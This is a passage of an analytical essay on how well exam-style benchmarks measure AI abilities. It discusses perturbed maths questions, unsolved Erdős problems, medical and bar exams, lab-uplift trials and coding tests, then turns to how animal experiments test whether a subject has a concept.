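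The next question is why they got worse, and the size of the numbers is part of the answer. In the template about toys, the new number of bouncy balls always lay between 85 and 200, whereas the original answer was 14. Długosz and colleagues measured how much a question demands in this respect by adding up the logarithms of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The original toy question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, which gives a γ of about 5.1. A new version with 80, 60, 70 and 350 requires the same reasoning but has a γ of about 8.1. The new questions had larger numbers overall, and after allowing for γ, the decline in accuracy was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight affected models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the critics in ICLR Blogposts estimated that the larger numbers in the toy template would lower accuracy by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone. This is most of the model's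 overall drop of 5.9 points, though other templates may differ.

Długosz and colleagues also varied the format of the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, so arithmetic errors probably caused it. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B declined only with the standard prompt. Larger numbers explained little of their decline, and the best available explanation is that they relied on learned patterns.

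None of these results measures the excess drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary in this way, but they did not test any pupils, and pupils surely also make more mistakes with larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues left out newer models, but questions at this level would probably reveal little about them, since the scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini barely fell even in 2024.

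### An irrelevant detail

Adding irrelevant details lowered scores much more, and the statistical criticism does not undermine this result, since all 25 models did significantly worse. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

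Some models improved considerably when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail, but others hardly improved at all. This counts somewhat against the idea that the models merely match patterns, because the prompt contained the pattern they needed.

A human comparison would be especially useful here. People expect a speaker to mention only what matters, so some pupils might also leave the small kiwis out of the count. That expectation is a weaker explanation for errors on other questions. One asks what a shopper should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, which gave last year's bill.

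### Letter puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet

A counterfactual task changes a convention that is common in the model's training data. In the ordinary alphabet, the answer to the puzzle "If abc changes to abd, how should cde change?" is cdf, because the last letter moves on by one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 four sets of analogy problems, one of them made up of letter puzzles like this. GPT-3 did better than people on three of the sets and nearly as well on the other.

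Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested whether GPT-3 and later GPT models could solve such puzzles without the ordinary alphabet. Some puzzles included an alphabet with a few letters out of order. If f and m trade places, for instance, the letter after e is m, so cde should change to cdm. Other puzzles used symbols instead of letters. With the alphabet $ % & * # @, if $ % & changes to $ % *, then % & * should change to % & #.

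Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Nearly all of the models' drop was therefore in excess of the human drop. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar pattern in most of their variations on the other problem sets.

In their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued that the altered puzzles had tested counting rather than analogical reasoning. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to locate a letter in a list and count along from it, and language models of that period were bad at counting letters. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, its failures largely disappeared.

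The reply is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the rule. A program can look up the letter after e, but GPT-4 still had to recognise that the puzzle called for the next letter and apply that to an unfamiliar alphabet. However, Lewis and Mitchell's result still holds. Without such a program, the models were less flexible than people, and a high score with the ordinary alphabet had hidden this. The reply also does not show how GPT-3 solved the original puzzles, because a different model with an extra tool may have solved them differently.

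The remaining dispute is whether finding one's place in a new alphabet is part of analogical reasoning or an auxiliary demand. Most people would probably call it an auxiliary demand, because it is more like using an index than noticing a similarity. But people managed it without a computer, so the models lacked something that people have. Printing a number under each letter would make the counting easier for both people and models, without giving either a program.

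### When the right answer is an unusual one

An altered puzzle often has a less familiar answer as well as a less familiar rule, and the unfamiliar answer can also lower a model's score. McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when they were probable sequences of words and only 13% when they were improbable.

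McCoy and colleagues attribute this to models learning to predict text, which leads them to favour probable words and so make more mistakes when the right answer is improbable. In the reordered alphabet, the model has to write cdm where ordinary text would nearly always have cdf. People decoding a message also guess from context, so they too might make more mistakes with odd sentences, though a careful person working letter by letter should not.

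In 2024 the same group tested o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still less accurate when the answer was improbable, and it wrote longer reasoning in those cases. Far stronger reasoning models have appeared since, so o1's results are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

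Testers who alter a question should therefore check how probable the new answer is. If they change the rule and also make the answer less probable, they cannot tell which change caused a drop in accuracy.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems are the strongest guard against memorised answers, because there is no existing solution for a model to have memorised. Many of the unsolved problems used to test AI come from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's problems on a website, which listed 652 as open in summer 2026.

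This safeguard fails if someone has already solved the problem without the testers knowing. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that he listed a problem as open on his website when he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Finding them was useful, but it was evidence of skill at searching for papers, not at proving theorems.

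Stronger evidence came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had made in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). But even a real solution is hard to interpret as a test result if nobody knows how many problems the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add that developers often do not disclose what an attempt cost or how much mathematicians helped.

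Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom built a benchmark to avoid these problems. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades, so an overlooked solution is less likely than it was in 2025.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so it gets no credit for guessing that a conjecture is true. It has a stored collection of papers from 2022 or earlier but no internet access, so it cannot look up a newer solution during the test.

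A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. This difference alone could easily be luck, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports extra attempts by Astra, some with larger budgets. Astra resolved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, so neither success was a fluke. It also resolved three more conjectures at least once. The attempts cost over $220,000 in all, and 172 of them, on 56 other conjectures, failed. Astra can therefore solve a few problems this hard, some of them reliably, but it fails at most of them.

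These successes rule out recitation of a finished proof, but they do not show how original the proofs are, since a new proof may combine methods that mathematicians already knew. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a range from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that can count as real research. The term "approximate retrieval" could in principle cover that whole range, but if it includes such recombination, it also describes much of what human mathematicians do. On a first inspection, Astra's six disproofs of the same conjecture used three distinct arguments, which is evidence against the idea that it had half-remembered a single argument.

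The failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because writing a proof in Lean is a heavy auxiliary demand. The prose proof about unit distances took 18 pages, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

Once someone solves an unsolved problem and publishes the proof, later models may also have trained on it. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. No model that Epoch had tested by then had training data recent enough to include any of these solutions. For later models, Epoch can leave out the solved problems and compare all models on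 the rest, currently 51. Those are probably harder, so a model that scores 0% on them may still be better than one that solved two of the original 68.

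## What a written exam does not show

A written licensing exam for doctors involves no patients. Examiners accept this because nearly everyone who sits it has spent years on hospital wards, and students who know more medicine also tend to be better at questioning a patient. The score is therefore evidence of skills that the exam never tests. A language model reaches the same score in a different way, so its score may not be evidence of those skills, even if none of the questions appeared in its training data. Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a test with good construct validity for humans can rest on assumptions that do not hold for a machine.

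Suppose 90% of students who can interview a patient pass a written exam, and 30% of those who cannot also pass. A student's pass then favours interviewing skill by a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. A model trained on thousands of textbooks might pass with probability 0.95 whether or not it can interview anyone, in which case its pass is no evidence about interviewing.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. One task was to repeat a list of digits forwards or backwards. On nine-digit lists forwards, the models averaged 75% and people 33%. On three-digit lists backwards, the models averaged 61% and people 96%. A person who can repeat nine digits can almost certainly reverse three, but that inference is unreliable for these models,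 so a tester who tried only the long forward lists would badly misjudge them. The digits stayed visible to the models, which reduced the forward task to copying but should have made the backward task easier too.

### Medical questions without the usual options

Models now do very well on medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores between 95.6% and 97.2% for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models on Japan's national medical examination.

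In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested how much the multiple-choice format contributes to such scores by giving 12 models 2,576 exam questions with the answer options and then without them. A separate model judged whether each free answer matched the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points.

Some of that loss probably has nothing to do with medical knowledge. Many exam questions ask for the best of the listed options, such as the most appropriate next step, and without the list a good doctor might also give a sensible answer that differs from the official one. We would need doctors' scores on the same open questions to work out how much more the models' scores dropped than doctors' would. Still, a patient does not arrive with four options, so the lower score is closer to what a user would get. The options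 also made the weaker models look better relative to the stronger ones. The larger model from each developer led the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and by 13.4 without them.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the correct option in multiple-choice questions, replacing it with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked 100 altered questions and confirmed that this was now the right answer in 68 of them. Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that reasons should keep its accuracy, because the medicine has not changed. All six models did worse, which the researchers took as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns.

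However, they did not test people, who also find such questions harder. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, made a similar change to MMLU questions and tested 28 models. They cite research by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell by about 20 points when "none of the above" was correct.

| Who answered | Study | Ordinary options | "None" is correct | Drop in points |
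|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | DiBattista and colleagues | 61.4% | 41.8% | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Tam and colleagues | 90.8% | 65.7% | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Tam and colleagues | 90.1% | 60.3% | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 92.6% | 83.8% | 9 |
| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Bedi and colleagues | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38 |

The students answered different questions from the models and started from a lower score, so one cannot simply subtract their drop from the models'. But the students' drop undermines the assumption that a candidate who reasons would keep the same score. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models in the medical study that reason at length before answering, fell less than the students' did.

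The drops may occur because models choose the least wrong option, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes. Exam candidates often do the same, and it works well unless every specific option is wrong. Tam and colleagues found much smaller drops in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and then notice that it is missing from the options.

They also found that a little training removes much of the problem. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions that included a "none of the above" option and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on ordinary questions. When "none of the above" was correct, the first model scored 57.7% and the copy 28.5%, but on ordinary questions both scored about 63%. The training also made the model choose the option too often, since its accuracy was 9 points lower than the copy's when "none of the above" was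 wrong. The training apparently taught the model to use the option without teaching it much about the subjects, so for this model, at least, handling the option was largely an auxiliary demand.

### From a written case to a person asking for help

Even an open question gives the model a complete description of the case. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025, later published in Nature Medicine), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when members of the public have to supply the description themselves. Nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People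 who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and did not always pick up the model's correct suggestions.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller trial in which doctors gained little from using GPT-4. In late 2023, 50 doctors were given up to six difficult cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have trained on them. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, although that figure comes from three runs on six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand.

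The 95% confidence interval for the benefit to doctors ran from −4 to 8 points, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. It also does not explain why the doctors scored so far below the model. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the proposed reasons, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions, remain untested.

The models did very well alone, so neither trial suggests that they lacked the medical knowledge. However, their scores did not predict the results when people depended on them. A developer could improve those results without teaching the model more medicine, perhaps by having it ask better questions.

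Researchers can test interviewing directly. *MentalHospital* (2026) simulated psychiatric consultations and used objective measures of clinical competence. On average, medical trainees scored 27 points higher than the strongest specialised medical model, and experts scored 37 points higher. The best models scored higher than the experts on expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and on the appropriateness of treatment. People who are good at choosing a treatment have usually also learned to interview, but these models were better than the experts at choosing treatments and worse at interviewing.

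### Virology knowledge and help in a laboratory

The same distinction matters for public safety, because developers and governments worry that a model could help an untrained person misuse biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. In the paper that introduced it, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists scored about 22% on questions from their own specialities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives a similar expert score of 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images. The report describes the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end.

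*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of practical work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance, using either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from three companies. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

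These results are consistent with those of the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices, not what the models themselves knew. A novice may not know what to ask, or may understand the advice but lack the manual skill to follow it. The models also contributed to the result by often giving wrong specifics in one task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

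The trial does not show that the models were useless, either. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the success rate with models could plausibly have been anything from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. This suggests a modest benefit, though the researchers chose the combined analysis only after seeing the core results. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and the trial cannot show how much the newer ones would help.

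### Code that passes its tests, and a bar exam percentile

Most coding benchmarks run automatic tests on a model's program and count it as correct if it passes. When a professional programmer's code passes, it is usually also readable and documented, because colleagues would send it back otherwise. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checked whether the same is true of models by giving 18 tasks from open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but none of the solutions that METR examined was ready to use. Common faults were missing documentation and too few new tests.

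For a larger study in 2026, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review solutions by models that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of these solutions, after adjusting for the fact that they also turned down some human contributions their projects had already accepted. But the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so the study doesn't show that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. Automatic tests can also reject correct code, as OpenAI found when it audited the same benchmark.

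An exam score can also mislead because of the people it is compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of candidates. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) reports that this comparison appeared to use candidates from a February sitting, many of whom had failed the previous July. Martínez estimated that the same score was at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time, and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 42nd and 15th percentiles of these groups. The overall percentile obscures this weakness, which would matter more in practice because the essays are closer to a lawyer's written work than the multiple-choice questions are.

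### How often benchmark designers check validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well their designers had justified them. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and this could be as little as an argument that the tasks were realistic. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

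The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies released themselves. Its figures also depend on judgement, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. Still, comparisons with realistic settings were uncommon, so the link between score and practical skill is often an assumption.

Bean and colleagues point out that a human exam used to test models also carries over design choices made for its original candidates. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

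### What correlated scores can show

The best argument for exams is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Statisticians can summarise this with a general factor, a single number for each model that predicts its scores on many tests:

sᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ · gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j, and gᵢ is the model's value on the general factor. The constant aⱼ describes how easy the benchmark is, bⱼ describes how strongly scores on it depend on the factor, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the score that the factor does not predict. If eᵢⱼ is small, results on a few benchmarks that are cheap to run are enough to predict results on many others. A strong general factor is also evidence that separate leaks do not explain high scores, since a leak of one benchmark would not raise a model's scores on dozens of unrelated ones.

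In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge ranked the models similarly. But the reasoning benchmarks correlated with the knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. A high reasoning score therefore predicts a high knowledge score, and the correlations are little evidence that the two kinds of benchmark measure different things.

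The general factor need not be a single ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size is a poor guide to vocabulary among adults. Similarly, more computation and better training data may improve many separate abilities of a model at once. Hou and colleagues found that the main factor in their psychological tasks closely followed model size, yet the larger models were not consistently closer to humans. They also found that grouping the tasks by the ability they are supposed to involve, such as working memory, predicted scores no more reliably than grouping them at random.

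Some of the correlation between benchmarks comes from their format. Desai and colleagues found that, for benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), a shared format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used another model to grade free-form answers formed, for the most part, a separate group. A factor calculated largely from multiple-choice exams may therefore partly measure skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

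Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If every model scored 40 points lower on a practical task than on an exam, the correlation would be perfect, but the exam would still greatly overstate how well the models do the task. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results show a similar pattern. In all six pairs, the larger model beat the smaller one both with and without the answer options, although every model did much worse without them. The exam scores predicted which model in each pair was better, but not whether either was good enough to rely on.

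The models in Desai and colleagues' study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Almost any difficult test will separate the smallest from the largest, which makes correlations look strong. The correlations are probably weaker among the few leading models that a hospital or company would choose between. In the medical comparison, for example, the multiple-choice exams could not reliably separate the top four.

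A hospital that wants to use exam scores to predict how well models will advise patients needs to measure both for the same set of models. If the models with higher exam scores also give better advice, the hospital can use the exam to rank similar models, and the gap between the two scores shows how much the exam overstates the quality of the advice. The hospital would have to repeat the check when developers change their training methods, because the new training might raise one score without the other.

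## How animal experiments test whether a subject has a concept

Examiners who write tests for people rely on what they already know about people. Researchers who study animals know much less about how their subjects solve a task and cannot ask them, so they have had to design tests that rely on fewer assumptions. They use many of these tests to find out whether an animal has a concept, such as "tree", "same" or "three".

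A smoke alarm can distinguish smoke from clean air, but nobody thinks it has a concept of smoke. Philosophers and animal researchers have proposed several accounts of what else a subject must be able to do to have a concept. These accounts predict different results, so experimenters can use them.

### Recognising a dead ant as dead

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, distinguish recognising a thing from recognising it *as* that thing. One of their examples is an ant species whose workers carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. The workers respond to oleic acid, a chemical that forms as a corpse decays. They also carry off bits of paper treated with an extract of corpses, and live nestmates daubed with the acid. In a normal nest only dead ants smell like this, so the workers recognise dead ants reliably. But they do not recognise the ants as dead, because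 no other evidence affects their behaviour.

People use many signs of death and can change which signs they trust. Since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, for example, they no longer take a missing pulse as proof. Someone who has mistaken a drugged person for a dead one will normally be more careful next time. Allen and Hauser conclude that people have an idea of death that is separate from any particular sign of it. They would credit an animal with a concept if its behaviour gave evidence of the same separation.

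Allen and Hauser proposed two thought experiments to look for such evidence. One uses vervet monkeys, because a vervet mother looks towards a hidden loudspeaker when it plays her infant's distress call. The experimenters would play the recording after the infant had died. If the mother looked towards the loudspeaker as usual, that would be no evidence of a concept. If she began to search, she might believe that the infant was nearby, or the call might have startled her because she knew that the infant was dead. If she ignored the call only days after the death, she had probably taken the loss as final, since a missing infant would be worth looking for. However, they acknowledge that she might have been busy or failed to hear the call. Experimenters could check this by playing another sound that vervets normally respond to.

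In the other experiment, one animal gets a drug that makes it unconscious and weakens its vital signs, and its companions watch it revive. Later the experimenters drug the same animal again, and then a different one. Companions that rely on fixed signs, as the ants do, should react the same way every time. If they stop treating either animal as dead, they have changed what they accept as evidence, which for Allen and Hauser would be the strongest sign of a concept. But the companions might have got used to motionless bodies, so the experimenters would need to check that they still react normally to an animal they have seen killed.

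### What other accounts predict

In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen put more weight on whether a subject notices its own errors. He argued that we can reasonably credit an animal with the concept of a tree if it systematically tells some trees from other things, can detect some of its own mistakes, and can learn to tell them apart better as a result. He offered these conditions as evidence of having a concept, not as a definition, just as blood on a suspect's socks is evidence of murder but not part of what murder is.

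To show that it has a concept, an animal has to detect its own mistakes without help. Suppose a monkey is sorting photographs and reaches for the "tree" button when it sees a stalk of celery. If it switches to the other button before any reward or buzzer, it has caught its own error. Ordinary learning explains the improvement if the monkey only improves after going without a reward.

Experimenters also look for self-monitoring by letting animals skip difficult trials. Smith, Beran and colleagues write in *Animal Metacognition* that researchers have tested apes, monkeys, rats, pigeons and a dolphin for self-monitoring, but that some of the methods allow a simpler explanation. For example, an animal asked to sort pictures into light and dark may skip the medium-grey ones because they have seldom earned it food, rather than because it is unsure.

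In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement, called the generality constraint: whoever can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". Someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the cup is cracked can also think that the kettle is cracked. An experimenter could look for something similar in an animal by training it to report the colour and shape of red squares and blue circles, then testing it on red circles. An animal that had learned each object as a whole would have to learn the red circle from scratch. Even a perfect score would fall well short of showing that the animal meets Evans's constraint, which covers every thought the subject can have.

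Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, set requirements that are easier to test. To have the concept "green", an animal must recognise green in many different objects and be able to represent their other properties, such as shape. It must be able to pick out the colour even when nothing about the object draws attention to it. It must also treat green as one of the colours, not just as a signal for food.

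Alex, an African grey parrot, could name more than 80 objects in English. In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg (1987) describes experiments in which Alex saw two objects and heard either "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for material. For a green wooden square and a green paper triangle, the right answer to "What's same?" is "color", and either "shape" or "mah-mah" is a right answer to "What's different?" Alex was right 82% to 85% of the time on pairs that included objects with unfamiliar combinations of colour, shape and material. Further trials confirmed that his answers depended on the question as well as on the objects.

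Alex's answers are good evidence for the last of Newen and Bartels's requirements, since he had to name the category and not the particular colour. Cueing is also a less likely explanation than it was for Clever Hans, because a head movement can signal when to stop tapping more easily than it can signal which of three words to say. However, Alex could have guessed correctly more than a third of the time. When two of the three answers are right, as they are for "What's different?" in the example, a random guess succeeds two-thirds of the time.

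| Account | Result that favours a concept | Result that a simpler process would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Hauser | After seeing a drugged companion revive, animals stop treating similar bodies as dead | They react to the same signs in the same way each time |
| Allen | The animal corrects a wrong choice before any feedback, and later makes fewer errors | It improves only through rewards |
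| Evans | The animal handles untrained combinations of familiar properties | It has to learn each combination separately |
| Newen and Bartels | The animal reports either the colour or the shape of an object, depending on the question | It gives the object the same response whatever the question |

Marchi and Newen (2024) raise Newen's earlier standard in *Concepts are specifically structured and handled mental files*. They argue that recognising a property and sorting by it are necessary for having a concept but not sufficient. A young child who has learned the colour and texture of one toy car does not yet have the concept of a car. She must also know which properties usually go together in cars, accept cars of other colours as cars, and tell cars from toy dogs and puppets. Meeting this standard predicts wider success than sorting by a single feature does, but the standard does not specify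 how many properties are enough.

### Whether these accounts ask too much

The philosopher Donald Davidson set a much higher standard than any of these. He argued that to believe a squirrel is in the tree, a dog would need many other beliefs about squirrels and trees. It would also need to understand that a belief can be false, which in his view requires language. If Davidson is right, no experiment on an animal without language could provide evidence of a belief. His argument also appears to exclude human infants, which many people take as a sign that his standard is too high.

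Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reply that beliefs are a matter of degree. They look at how many different things a subject can do with the same information. A man who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach because he wants a tan, or stay indoors because he is worried about skin cancer. A piping plover is flexible in learning which people threaten its nest, but it uses that information only for one routine, pretending to have a broken wing whenever one of them approaches.

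On this view, experimenters should measure how widely an animal can use what it has learned, rather than look for a single point at which belief begins. This also makes the generality constraint easier to apply. An animal that can recombine colours and shapes, but not colours and places, has part of what Evans required. Allen's conditions avoid the objection differently. He offered them only as evidence, so an animal that never corrects itself may still have the concept.

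### Pictures that the animal has not seen

The most common method is the transfer test, in which the subject faces new cases that share only the relevant property with the ones it has learned. In a 1976 study, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable trained pigeons to peck for food when a photograph showed a tree. For other pigeons, the target was water or a particular person. Some pictures were deliberately difficult, showing distant or partly hidden trees, and some of the pictures without trees showed similar-looking things, such as celery and a vine on a wall. The pigeons did well and could also sort photographs they had never seen.

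The new photographs were essential because pigeons remember pictures very well. In 1984 Vaughan and Greene reported that pigeons had memorised which of 320 slides were rewarded, even though the slides had been divided arbitrarily. A pigeon could therefore score well on hundreds of familiar tree pictures without noticing what they had in common. A pigeon that had only memorised the old pictures could do no better than chance on new ones.

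Allen and Hauser argue that transfer to new photographs does not establish that the pigeons have a concept of a tree. They compare the pigeons with a person who learns to sort distributors from other engine parts by shape. That person could correctly sort distributors they had never seen without knowing what a distributor does. Someone who knew its function could also recognise one of an unusual shape, and reject an object that only looked like one. The pigeon experiments did not include a comparable test, such as one using an accurate model of a tree. Allen and Hauser also cite a 1988 study in which D'Amato and van Sant trained capuchin monkeys to pick out photographs of people. The experimenters thought the monkeys had a concept of a person, but admitted that the monkeys might have been responding to visual similarity.

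A transfer test is therefore better the more the new cases differ from the old ones. To test for the concept "same", experimenters can change the kind of property the animal has to match. As Song and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stimulus dependent emergence of understanding the same different concept in budgerigars*, an animal that has learned the concept by matching shapes should also be able to match colours, where remembering particular shapes would not help.

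### How many pictures the animal learns from

The number of pictures used in training can change what an animal learns. Bodily, Katz and Wright (2008) showed five pigeons a sample cartoon and rewarded them for pecking whichever of two further cartoons matched it. The birds began with a set of three cartoons. The experimenters tested them on new cartoons, doubled the training set, and repeated this until the set contained 768. The birds were at chance on new cartoons at first, but by the end they were more than 80% correct on both new and familiar ones. Rane and colleagues write in *Position* that the pigeons memorised what to do when the set was small, such as 24 pictures, and followed the matching rule when it was large.

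A simple count suggests why. Each display has a sample, a matching picture and a non-matching one, and the match can be on the left or the right. A set of n pictures can therefore produce this many displays:

D = 2n(n − 1)

For 3 pictures, D is 12, which a pigeon can easily learn by heart. For 24 pictures it is 1,104, and for 768 it is 1,178,112. A pigeon could not be expected to learn over a million displays one at a time, but it could instead learn one rule for each picture, such as "after the duck, peck the duck". Learning 768 such rules is less obviously beyond a pigeon, given what Vaughan and Greene found. Only tests with the new pictures can rule out this kind of memorising.

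Suppose a pigeon gets 9 of 10 new pictures right. The probability of that result is about 27% if the pigeon follows the matching rule with 80% accuracy, and about 1% if it guesses between two pictures, so the likelihood ratio is about 27 to 1 in favour of the rule. The experimenters have to use only the first few encounters with each new picture, because a pigeon that gets food for correct answers may soon memorise the new pictures too.

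If training had stopped at 24 pictures, someone could have concluded from the pigeons' failure to transfer that pigeons cannot learn the rule. Species differ in how many examples they need. *Abstract concept formation in African grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* notes that some members of the crow family reached full transfer after training with only a few examples. The experimenters trained four grey parrots with eight cards. Among the number cards, two with the same number looked different, so a parrot could not match them by finding an identical picture.

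### Taking away the shortcuts

Experimenters can also design control conditions to rule out a particular shortcut. The chimpanzees in Farrer's 1967 matching study, for example, had learned what to choose in particular displays. Experimenters can detect such learning by hiding the sample and leaving the choices in view. A chimpanzee that compares the choices with the sample then has to guess, while one that has memorised the displays can still choose correctly.

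Number is especially hard to isolate because other properties usually change with it. If all the dots are the same size, four dots cover twice the area of two, so a monkey that picks the card with more black on it will seem to respond to number. The experimenter can make the total area equal, but then each dot on the four-dot card must be half as large, and the monkey could succeed by looking for smaller dots.

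| Size of the dots | Black area of 4 dots compared with 2 | Size of each dot on the four-dot card | Shortcut that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Twice as large | The same | Compare the areas |
| Total area equal | The same | Half as large | Compare the dot sizes |
| Varied at random | Sometimes larger, sometimes smaller | Unpredictable | Neither |

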